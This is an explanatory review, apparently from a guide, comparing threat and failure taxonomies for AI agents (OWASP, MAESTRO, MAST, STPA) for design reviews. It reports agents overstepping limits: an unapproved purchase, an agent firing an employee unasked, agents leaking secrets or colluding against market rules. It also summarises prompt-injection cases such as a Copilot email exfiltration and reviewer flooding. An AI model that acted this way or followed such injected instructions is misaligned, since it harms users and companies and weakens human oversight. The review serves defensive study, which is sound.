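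Two of OWASP's controls for overworked reviewers could create new problems. One is automating low-risk approvals, which would help an attacker who splits a harmful action into minor-looking steps, as Microsoft's red teamers did. The other is using AI-assisted explanations to help reviewers decide faster, although Microsoft distrusts an agent's own account of its actions. A team can still use both controls if it assesses the risk of the whole sequence of actions and shows reviewers the real tool call next to any summary.

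The controls for human manipulation look weakest. Both reactive controls repeat items from the first playbook and concern changes in the agent's goals. In OWASP's example, an attacker gets a copilot to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and the user pays the wrong account. Checking the account number against the supplier's existing record before payment would address this much more directly.

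### The expense-claims example

OWASP includes three sample threat models, although its introduction refers to four. One covers an agent that extracts information from employees' expense claims, processes the attached documents and routes the claims through a company's financial workflow. OWASP lists nine threats to this agent, each with a short statement of the risk and an example.

The examples help reviewers imagine possible attacks. In the memory poisoning entry, the agent at first flags fraudulent claims, but someone keeps submitting slightly altered versions until it starts treating them as normal. In the goal manipulation entry, hidden instructions in a submitted document lead the agent to prioritize speed over verification. In the tool misuse entry, an invoice causes the agent to export customer records and email them to an attacker.

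The entries contain little detail for use as review records. The next table compares the entry for T10, overwhelming the human in the loop, with the main columns of an FMEA worksheet.

| Worksheet column | What the T10 entry supplies |
|---|---|
| Element | Human review of approval requests |
| Failure mode | Reviewers approve fraudulent transactions without checking them |
| Cause | A prompt injection makes the agent send them thousands of low-priority requests |
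| Final effect | Implied: the company pays a fraudulent claim |
| Existing controls | Nothing |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | Nothing |
| Mitigation | Nothing specific to this system; the playbook for people has general controls |
| Evidence | Nothing |

Without scores or any other ranking, a team can't tell whether to deal with tired reviewers before poisoned invoices. It also needs to know which controls already exist to tell whether the attack would work at all. For example, the company might already cap what the agent can pay without a second signature, which would greatly reduce the damage from most of the nine threats.

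OWASP also gives too little information about the system for a reader to check the entries. The memory example requires an agent that learns from past claims. The entry on untraceability requires a logging agent that can delete records. The rogue-agent entry describes a different system, in which a compromised human-resources agent grants fraudulent pay rises. None of these parts appears in OWASP's one-sentence description. OWASP has gone to the second of threat modelling's four questions, "What can go wrong?", without settling the first, "What are we working on?"

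OWASP also does not explain why eight threats are absent. One of them is identity spoofing, though a false claim in a colleague's name is an obvious fraud to consider. T16 and T17 appear only in the copilot example, perhaps because OWASP did not revisit the other two examples after adding them. A reader cannot tell whether someone ruled out a missing threat or nobody considered it, so a team that copies this format should add a line for every threat it drops.

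### Attackers everywhere

In OWASP's main table, 15 of the 17 definitions assume an attack or a malicious component. The exceptions are T7, on misaligned behaviour, and T8, on untraceable actions. For T7, the main table describes an agent that develops a harmful strategy "without direct malicious input", but the longer description under the six questions begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection. The T7 example has an attacker in two of the three sample threat models, but not in the third, where a smart-home agent approves suspicious access requests to avoid complaints from users.

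This focus is natural for a security organisation, but it leaves ordinary mistakes without a good place in the list. Suppose an employee honestly claims 10,000 yen and the expense agent pays 10,000 dollars. Nobody has attacked or deceived anyone, and a perfect log would help only after the payment. T5 comes closest, but OWASP defines it as an attack and leaves plain hallucination to its list for language-model applications. Microsoft's catalogue has rows for hallucinations and misinterpretation of instructions, and either would prompt a reviewer to ask about this kind of mistake.

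The entries also mix causes, failure modes and effects. Supply chain compromise is a way for an attacker to get in, tool misuse is something the agent does, and untraceability is a missing control. One incident can therefore belong in several rows. In 2025 an attacker inserted a prompt into the code repository of Amazon Q, a coding agent, telling it to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly published the altered version. OWASP cites this as an example of supply chain compromise, and adds that the prompt failed to execute as intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, writing for the same initiative in the same month, use Amazon Q as their example of tool misuse.

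Both labels are defensible, because one describes how the instruction arrived and the other describes what it would have made the agent do. The initiative's two lists also classify an incident at Replit differently. Counting threats can therefore mislead a team. Eight threats recorded for a copilot may be eight consequences of a single cause, and one good control on outside content could reduce them all. Writing the cause and the failure mode in separate columns, as in an FMEA, shows which threats share a cause.

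### MAESTRO and the second T16

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that sorts threats by layer of the system. An online playbook for the method, in MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, uses seven layers:

- the foundation model
- data operations, such as document stores and search indexes
- agent frameworks
- deployment infrastructure
- evaluation and observability
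- security and compliance
- the agent ecosystem

In a MAESTRO review, the team considers the business context and then lists every component. It assigns each component to a layer and marks the trust boundaries and data flows between them. Finally, it looks for threats within each layer and for chains that cross layers. In one such chain in the expense system, the model hallucinates a rule, a search of the policy documents returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis. Reviewers who examined the model, the search and the payment tool separately might find each acceptable.

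OWASP chose not to organise its threat list around MAESTRO because it thinks formal methods can put off newcomers trying to understand unfamiliar threats. It also wanted to concentrate on threats specific to agents, whereas MAESTRO covers traditional machine-learning and application threats too. OWASP advises teams to choose whichever method suits their organisation, and its own April 2025 guide to multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO.

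OWASP's concern about newcomers is reasonable, because the MAESTRO playbook has 57 rows, more than three times as many as OWASP's list. The playbook starts with T1 to T15, adds entries numbered up to T47 with two numbers reserved, and ends with 12 "blindspot" threats.

The extra rows give T16 and T17 different meanings. In version 1.1 of OWASP's list, T16 is the abuse of protocols between agents and T17 is supply chain compromise. In MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, which retells the examples in OWASP's April 2025 guide, T16 is model inconsistency, where the agent approves a claim once and flags the identical claim the next time. T17 is semantic drift, where the company has changed its expense policy but the agent still retrieves the old rules from an outdated index. Both sources use these labels for threats to the same kind of system, an agent for expense claims.

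The playbook's *Case Studies* page presents its findings as derived from the OWASP guide, while its *Threat Taxonomy* page calls everything from T16 upwards local to the playbook and outside OWASP's official list. "T17" on its own in a review record is ambiguous, so teams should write the threat's name and the version of the list beside the number.

The MAESTRO entries help offset OWASP's bias towards attackers. Of the seven extended threats to the expense agent, five need no attacker: the two above, an agent that skips a validation step because of a flaw in its workflow, credentials accidentally left in a code repository, and a policy engine that applies a default policy instead of the one for the employee's department. The skipped validation step is especially useful. It is closer to Operator's unapproved egg order than anything in Microsoft's catalogue or OWASP's list, because it leads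 a reviewer to check whether the software lets the agent go from gathering information to acting with no step in between.

The playbook also contains a sound rule for choosing controls: a preventive control must not depend on the model's compliance. Reviewers could apply this rule to every item in OWASP's playbooks.

### The Top 10 for agents

In December 2025 OWASP also published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the risks it considers most critical. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The table matches each risk to the threats with the closest definitions, and gives the incident, if any, that Sotiropoulos and colleagues name for it.

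| Risk | Nearest threats | Named incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | T6 | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | T2 | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | T3, T9 | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | T17, T16 | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | T11 | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | T1 | Gemini memory attack |
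| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | T12, T16 | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5 | None |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | T15 | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | T13, T7 | Replit |

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains how several of these attacks work. In a variant of EchoLeak, an attacker emails hidden instructions to a Microsoft Copilot user. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, Copilot uses the user's permissions to send earlier messages and attachments outside the company. In the AutoGPT case, an agent on a routine task visits a web page controlled by an attacker and follows an instruction there to download and run a script, which runs the attacker's code on the host computer.

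The launch post names incidents for six of the Top 10 risks, so TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* is only partly right to describe the list as built from real incidents rather than theory. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos gives a hypothetical case in which one security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and others shut down parts of the network in response. This case is plausible but weaker evidence than EchoLeak.

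The longer list is better for a design review. Its questions connect threats to parts of the drawing, and it has rows for resource overload and missing logs, which have no entry of their own in the Top 10. The Top 10 also covers approval steps less fully. Its ASI09 entry concerns people who trust a persuasive agent too much, and the launch post doesn't mention wearing people down with requests, a technique that worked for Microsoft's red team. A team with only an hour could reasonably use the Top 10 to decide where to start.

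The Top 10's entry on cascading failures is worth adding to any review of a system with several agents. Sotiropoulos defines these failures as the spread of "a single fault or malicious event" from agent to agent. Unlike T5, the entry includes accidents and doesn't require a hallucination. It also gives reviewers a question about spreading failures, which Microsoft's catalogue lacks.

OWASP released several companion documents in 2026. In June it introduced a framework for comparing an organisation's governance of agents with its adoption of them (Poireault, *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, 2026). In September it took over the Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcing limits on agents while they run. In November it published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), the second edition of its guide for builders.

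The new edition of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, also from September, may be the year's most useful release for reviewers. OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power or freedom than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, an OWASP contributor, says the experts' views and the incident record match most clearly on this risk.

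Excessive agency has no T number in OWASP's list. OWASP treats it as partly covering tool misuse and privilege compromise, whose definitions both require an attacker. Microsoft's personnel agent, which fires an employee without being asked, would fit neither definition. A team working from T1 to T17 should add a row for excessive agency that lists each thing the agent can do that its task doesn't require.

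## Lists built from recorded failures: MAST and the 2026 fault study

OWASP's list has no suitable entry for ordinary mistakes, such as an expense agent paying $10,000 on a claim for 10,000 yen. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) catalogues mistakes like this one. None of its 14 failure modes requires an attacker. All of them were observed in traces, the recorded sequences of messages, tool calls and results from agent runs, whereas Microsoft's 2025 entries rest largely on expert judgement.

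### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started without a predefined list of failure modes. Six experts examined 150 traces of agents writing programs or solving maths problems in five open-source frameworks, which are ready-made systems for running groups of agents. The experts labelled whatever went wrong, compared labels across frameworks, and grouped them into failure modes. They stopped when further traces added nothing new.

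The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent a little over 20 hours on them. If the experts divided the traces evenly, they had about an hour per trace, which is too little to read every line closely. They may have missed some of the less obvious failures.

Next, three annotators tested whether they could apply the draft list consistently. They independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and they did this three times with different traces. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

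kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached a high average of 0.88 in the final rounds, but only after spending about ten hours settling their differences, so a new team using the list should expect to agree less. On two frameworks that weren't used to develop the list, human annotators reached 0.79 without changing the definitions.

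Finally, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 language model label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a comparison with human labels, o1's labels matched 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators would agree about 74% of the time by chance, and (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) is 0.77. About one in six of the failures o1 reported was wrong, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures that people had marked.

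### The 14 modes and their shares

The percentages below come from the final version of October 2025. They are shares of all the failures o1 labelled, so they don't show how often a run fails.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | 1.1 Disobeying the task specification | The agents break a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | 1.2 Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
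| | 1.3 Step repetition | The agents redo finished steps | 15.7% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | 2.2 Failing to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
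| | 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something others need | 0.85% |
| | 2.5 Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | 2.6 Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | 3.1 Premature termination | The work ends before it is complete | 6.2% |
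| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but gives the wrong answer | 9.1% |

Some papers still cite older figures. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, describes the first version of the study, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes another version, based on just over 200 traces, in which the three groups had shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%.

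Even the final shares are a poor guide to a new design. Three frameworks, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, supplied 83% of the traces, while three others supplied 30 traces each. Nearly a quarter of the traces came from two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, and o1 labelled 327 of those 400 traces as containing step repetition. The rest came from GPT-4, its GPT-4o successors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers have long since replaced with far more capable models. A team that copied these percentages into the occurrence column of an FMEA would be rating its own design by failures recorded in other systems.

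### Three questions for a design

The modes themselves are more useful, because a reviewer can turn each one into a question about the design. In mode 1.5, for example, agents don't recognise when to stop. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the model, this happened in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but three of 100 MetaGPT runs. MetaGPT more often ended too early, in 47 runs compared with one for ChatDev. Both frameworks used the same model, and their failures differed because they organise the work differently.

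A reviewer should therefore ask who or what may end a task, what check must pass first, and what happens if it never passes. For the expense agent, a good answer might be that only the payment system can close a claim, after checking that the amount and currency match the receipt, and that any claim still open after 20 steps goes to a person.

For mode 3.2, incomplete verification, a reviewer can ask what each check compares the result with and which wrong results would still pass. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although no check tested it against the rules of chess. In the expense system, a checker that confirms only that the amount is a valid number would approve the 10,000 dollars.

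For mode 2.4, information withholding, reviewers can ask which agent holds each fact that a step needs and what makes that agent send it. In one trace, an agent that managed a phone app had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't request it, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats will solve such problems, because agents often fail to infer what information other agents need. For facts the designer can foresee, though, a required field is a simple control. For example, it can stop an expense claim with no currency from reaching the payment step.

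Information withholding is the rarest of the 14 modes, but a team should still consider it. In a comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs, it appeared almost only in the failed ones. Faulty verification was common in both successful and failed runs, so a system can get the right answer even when its checks would have missed a wrong one.

### What changing the design achieved

Cemri and colleagues also changed two of the systems and measured the results. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents playing a chief executive, a chief technology officer, programmers and reviewers. The original version completed eight of 32 small programming tasks (25.0%).

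The researchers noticed that one agent, the chief product officer, sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early. They rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewers to look for edge cases specific to the task. ChatDev then completed 11 tasks (34.4%). In another version, they changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review or it reached a maximum number of rounds. That version completed 13 tasks (40.6%), which is 15.6 percentage points more than the original.

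The final version of the paper keeps the 15.6-point figure but explains it in two ways. The main text attributes it to an added check against the task's overall objective, while the appendix describes the review loop. Both involve more checking. A team that wants to copy the change should follow the appendix, which gives the details.

The second system, built with AG2, solved maths problems. Here the researchers used 200 problems and repeated each experiment six times.

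| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better instructions, with a verification section | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Only the verifier could end the conversation in the redesigned version. Both changes clearly improved results with GPT-4o, but the redesign's small gain with GPT-4 could easily have been chance.

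These experiments show that some failures come from the design, since performance improved while the model stayed the same. They are weaker evidence of how much a redesign can achieve. ChatDev's headline gain was five more tasks completed out of 32, with no repeat runs reported, and it still failed 19. On HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, the new structure raised its score only from 89.6% to 91.5%. Because the AG2 redesign helped one model but did not clearly help the other, a team should test a control with the model it plans to use, and test it again after changing models.

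### Tracing faults to components

A MAST label describes what the agents did, but often doesn't show which part of the software needs to change. If an agent repeats a step, for example, the instructions may be unclear or the program may have lost the record that the step was finished. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) instead collected bug reports and code fixes from 40 popular open-source Python agent projects on GitHub. After filtering, partly with GPT-4.1, they had 13,602 reports and fixes. They sampled 385 and gave each one a fault type, a symptom and a root cause.

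A fault here is a defect in the software, so it belongs in the cause column of an FMEA. The symptom a developer sees is closer to a failure mode. Shah and colleagues identified 34 fault types in 14 categories, 12 kinds of symptom and 12 root causes. They assigned every fault type to one of four parts of an agentic system, so a reviewer can go through the drawing part by part. The table adds a possible review question for each part.

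| Part of the system | Faults | Example | Question for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Faulty stopping logic in AutoGen let an agent keep running | What stops the agent, whatever the model does? |
| Context and memory | 67 | CAMEL stored memories with inconsistent times | How does the agent tell a current fact from an old one? |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | SWE-agent sent a tool wrongly structured arguments | What checks a tool call before it goes out? |
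| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | MindsDB hid errors from a deletion | How does the agent learn that an action has failed? |

The published counts add up to 370, not 385, the number of reports and fixes studied, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The large number of infrastructure faults also needs careful reading, because nearly half of them concern installing software or keeping it compatible with its dependencies. Of the 385 reports and fixes, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications, so a company building an expense agent would probably see a different mix of faults.

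The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was mismatched data formats, where one component produces data in a form the next doesn't expect. Changes in outside software caused another 21.9%. Both occur at the connections between components, which a design drawing shows as lines. For each connection, the team can write down the expected format, what checks it, and what happens when the check fails.

Shah and colleagues also looked for symptoms and causes that often occur together. Of 24 cases in which an agent behaved oddly, for instance by repeating steps or forgetting its role, 12 resulted from problems in how the software tracked its state. Such problems caused only 14.1% of faults overall. A team worried about step repetition, the most common mode in MAST, therefore has reason to check how the design records finished work before rewriting the model's instructions. Other links are close to circular,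 such as the finding that faults in handling errors often lead to unhandled errors.

In a survey, 145 developers rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and 83.8% said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. The researchers recruited some of them from the leading contributors to the same 40 projects, so this agreement isn't very surprising. The developers' complaints are more informative. They said the taxonomy lacked entries for answers that look right but are wrong, poor coordination between agents, and agents that keep calling paid services after finishing the job. They also wanted more explicit treatment of approval steps, which sometimes leave work waiting forever or fail to enforce the required check. Reviewers can add all of these to their worksheet.

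### Separating source, failure and harm

Neither MAST nor the fault study is much help with severity. Repeating a step might waste a few cents or pay a supplier twice, and MAST has the same label for both. *Agent DoG* (2026), a January paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about software that monitors agents, separately lists eight sources of risk, 11 failure modes and ten kinds of harm. The laboratory criticises catalogues that put prompt injection, a source of problems, next to unauthorised access, a consequence.

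Operator's unapproved egg order fits this scheme well. If the model was at fault, the source is an internal failure of the agent. The failure mode is "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", whose definition mentions spending money, and the harm is financial. The three lists correspond roughly to the cause, failure mode and final effect columns in an FMEA, so a team can use them to fill in those columns.

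In November 2026, the laboratory expanded the scheme to 18 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms for agents that work for hours at a time. *AgentDoG2* (2026) includes several failures that a reviewer might otherwise overlook because they happen late in a task. An agent may fail to revoke temporary access, act on an expired permission, carry on after someone tells it to stop, or pass on an unverified claim as verified.

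The paper comes with 1,000 long traces, but they can't show how common these failures are because the laboratory generated them to illustrate the taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues, by contrast, derived their taxonomy from traces.

### What past traces leave out

A list built from recorded failures has three advantages over a list of plausible ones. Every entry describes something that has happened, researchers can measure how consistently people apply the labels, and a team can use the same labels to compare a system before and after a redesign.

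The drawback is that the list depends on what somebody recorded. MetaGPT and AutoGen, from which AG2 developed, appear in both MAST and the fault study, but the two lists are very different. In MAST's traces, agents often repeat themselves and contradict their own reasoning. The fault study's bug reports mostly concern malformed data, crashes and failed installations, and odd agent behaviour accounts for only 6.8% of the symptoms. People presumably report a bug when something visibly breaks, and they often don't notice a wrong answer that seems plausible.

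Selection can also happen after the runs are recorded. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a taxonomy built only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it could miss failures that did no damage. Commercial systems are largely absent too. Cemri and colleagues considered including Manus, a general-purpose commercial agent, but left it out because they couldn't get full traces.

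A list built from traces also covers only the kinds of system that produced them. All the agents in MAST's traces worked towards a shared goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs of 2026 models in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation. It lists 20 failure modes, including agents revealing their own side's secrets and agents colluding to defeat the rules of a market, neither of which MAST lists.

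In one of their scenarios, a supplier and a customer settled a dispute over poor service for $24,000. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the problem. MAST's row for withholding information would be misleading here, because withholding was part of the agent's job. Anyone using MAST to review negotiating agents should first ask whose interests each agent serves.

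Many of the older failure modes still occur with the newer models. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a legal agent that listed an expert report as "not provided" when another agent in its directory had the report and nobody had asked for it. Lead agents also submitted work before the other agents had replied. A reviewer could classify the first case as failing to ask for clarification and the second as premature termination. The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against the source, which is incomplete verification in MAST's terms.

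*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three newly observed failures with the entries in MAST. Two fit, but the third, in which agents trying to agree settled on a midpoint, doesn't map cleanly to any single entry.

The best way to use MAST is therefore to keep its 14 rows, ignore the percentages and leave room for failures that fit none of the rows. Reviewers can predict some gaps from how the researchers chose their data. Cemri and colleagues studied agents running without people, so MAST has no row for an approval step. A team whose expense agent needs a manager's signature must work out from its own design how that step could fail.

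## Deriving failures from the design: hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could fail from its design, without using a failure catalogue. Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed it since 2004, and engineers use it widely for aircraft and self-driving cars. The team starts with the losses it wants to avoid and works back through the design to find how they could happen.

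The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the idea with an incident on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the parked rental cars, and service stopped until tow trucks cleared the decks. The devices, cars and ferries had all worked as designed. Reviewers going through the parts in an FMEA might easily not have considered what would happen on a ferry.

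### The steps

Suppose a company wants an agent that arranges meetings for its employees. The team first lists the losses, which can be anything a stakeholder would find unacceptable. For this agent, the losses might include colleagues learning an employee's private information or people missing meetings.

The team next identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "people can read event details not meant for them" or "attendees' calendars show different times for a meeting". Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. "The model hallucinates" would therefore not count as a hazard, although it might cause one. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the system, for example that all attendees' calendars must show the same time for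 a meeting.

The second step is a diagram of who controls what. From top to bottom, it shows the employee, the agent, the calendar service and the attendees' calendars. Arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller also has a "process model", which is its set of assumptions about the things it controls. Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw. For instance, if the agent gets no feedback on whether an invitation arrived, it has no way to determine when to send another.

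In the third step, the team reviews every command to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. In the fourth step, it writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur, and considers how a correct command might not take effect.

### Four ways to send an invitation badly

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the meeting agent's tool for sending calendar invitations.

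| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The employee moves a meeting, and the agent sends no new invitation | Calendars show different times |
| Given when harmful | The agent copies the title of a private medical appointment into a colleague's invitation | People can read details not meant for them |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent sends two changes in the wrong order, so the old time replaces the new one | Calendars show different times |
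| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops partway through a list of 40 attendees | Calendars show different times |

The last kind applies only to actions that take time. For an invitation to one person, the reviewer would write "not applicable" and give the reason. A weekly meeting left in everyone's calendar after the project ends would count as a missing cancellation, which the team would find when it applied the four kinds to the cancel command.

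Each entry has to state the context, because sending an invitation is not unsafe in itself. The team should also consider errors in the details the agent fills in, such as missing or extra guests or the wrong time zone.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete". The categories may be complete, but a team can still fail to think of a context in which an invitation would do harm.

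The catalogues are weakest on necessary actions that the agent omits, such as an invitation it never sends. Microsoft's taxonomy and OWASP's threat list have no entry for these omissions, and the closest entries in MAST concern messages between agents or work that ends early. The Department of Defense's 1980 list includes failure to operate on time. But most of its conditions describe a malfunctioning part, and the tool that sends the medical appointment to a colleague is working correctly.

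The team then writes the scenarios. The agent might send no new invitation for any of these reasons:

- It wrongly assumes that the calendar service notifies attendees automatically.
- The service confirms the new time but doesn't report who has been told.
- The agent's instructions mention notifying people only about cancelled meetings.
- The agent sends the invitation, but a mail filter blocks it.
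- Text hidden in the event description tells the agent not to notify one of the attendees.

The hidden text is an indirect prompt injection. To cover security in STPA, the team also asks at this step how an adversary could alter the commands or the feedback. The team then lists the attack alongside the innocent causes of the same failure and can see whether one control would deal with several of them. If ordinary software sent the invitations whenever an event changed, the agent's assumptions, its instructions and the hidden text would no longer matter. The mail filter would still be a problem, so the software should also report failed deliveries.

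Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action in the analysis even if the design already has a safeguard against it. This advice would have helped with Operator's egg order. A reviewer would have written "submits an order when the user has asked only for a search" and then had to work out how that could happen despite OpenAI's rule requiring confirmation.

### From hazards to rules for a calendar agent

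*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a shortened form of STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, one to list events with all their details, one to update an event, and one to send an email.

In the paper's example, a user adds a calendar appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the reason for it. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. The leak is possible because one tool can read everything in the calendar and another can email other people.

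Doshi and colleagues find the losses by listing the people the agent affects, including attendees who never use it, and asking what each values. They then turn two of the resulting requirements into rules that software can check.

| | Privacy | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Private information leaks | Attendees hear about changes late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change |
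| Enforceable rule | An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and no email may contain data private to its recipient | One email to each attendee must directly follow every update |

The privacy rule is a large improvement on the requirement, which depends on the model identifying the name of the appointment as sensitive, and it might not. The rule bars the agent from telling Bob anything about the appointment because he isn't attending it. It also covers information derived from private data, so a paraphrase would break it.

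Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to intercept every tool call and check it against the rules. The software would block some calls, require others, allow safe ones without asking the user, and ask the user to confirm unclear ones. It needs labels that show whether data is private, whether a tool's output is trustworthy, and what each tool can do. The Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting tools, makes these labels optional, and they propose making them compulsory.

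The hardest problem is that a model that has read the whole calendar could put any of it into an email. One suggested policy is to block all emails once the agent has listed the events. But the agent presumably has to list them to find a conflict, so this policy would also block the notifications that the other rule requires. Another suggestion is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would still allow those notifications.

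The researchers tested the rules on a mathematical model of the system using Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. This is good evidence that the rules work together, but it doesn't show that a real calendar would label its data correctly. The researchers also had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's calls.

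The paper's shortened STPA also leaves out the control diagram and the table of the four kinds of unsafe control action. The paper mentions that the agent might move an important meeting or delete a critical event, but neither rule would prevent these errors. Applying the four kinds to the update tool would have brought both into the analysis.

### A language model as the analyst

Listing the four kinds of unsafe control action for every command is tedious, and researchers have begun using language models to do it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and used it to analyse its own design.

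The model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure from a short description of the system. Ordinary code then creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The model has to fill each entry with an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a kind. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the code creates no entries for that controller. Further checks flag problems such as vague constraints and unverified safety standards. The tool won't email a report that fails these checks unless an engineer writes a justification.

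When the researchers treated such a tool as the system under review, the hazards included an unlogged model call, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered description that steered the analysis. They derived eight principles for running the tool, such as logging every call, and 21 for the content of the analysis, such as covering all four kinds of unsafe action and giving every constraint a testable condition.

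Tetteh and colleagues then checked how many of these principles appeared in the analysis that the tool wrote about itself.

| Models | Principles in the prompt | Content principles found (of 21) | Running principles found (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | All 29 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | All 29 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | None | 14 | 6 |

The paper's claim that the stronger pair "recovers" the principles is generous, because the prompt listed all 29. The weaker pair found more without the list, which suggests that the models weren't simply copying from it, but also that the scores are noisy. Over three runs without the list, the weaker pair averaged 4.7 of the eight running principles.

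The score also depends on the amount of text. When the researchers lengthened the tool's description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, the weaker pair's score on the running principles rose from three to eight. A program counted a principle as present if certain keywords appeared, and it agreed only moderately with a language model that judged the same analyses (a kappa of 0.39). No safety engineers have scored the analyses. The check therefore shows whether an analysis mentions the expected subjects, and mentioning them is much easier than finding the hazards an expert would find.

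The keywords do at least distinguish between kinds of system, since they almost never matched the running principles in analyses of an emergency braking system. For a code-review assistant, the stronger pair again scored eight out of eight. The assistant's description mentions neither logging nor prompt injection, but the prompt again included the principles.

A separate experiment is more useful to a team that wants a model's help with STPA. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to elicit bad practice from the tool, such as inventing a citation or omitting one of the four kinds of unsafe control action. Adding the 21 content principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, on a rubric the researchers wrote themselves. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

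A person still has to check the result. On three hardware systems, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, so the length of the list depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-V3, eight answers broke off early, and the tool recorded those entries as not applicable. A hurried reader could think the analysis had ruled those failures out.

### STPA and FMEA on the same systems

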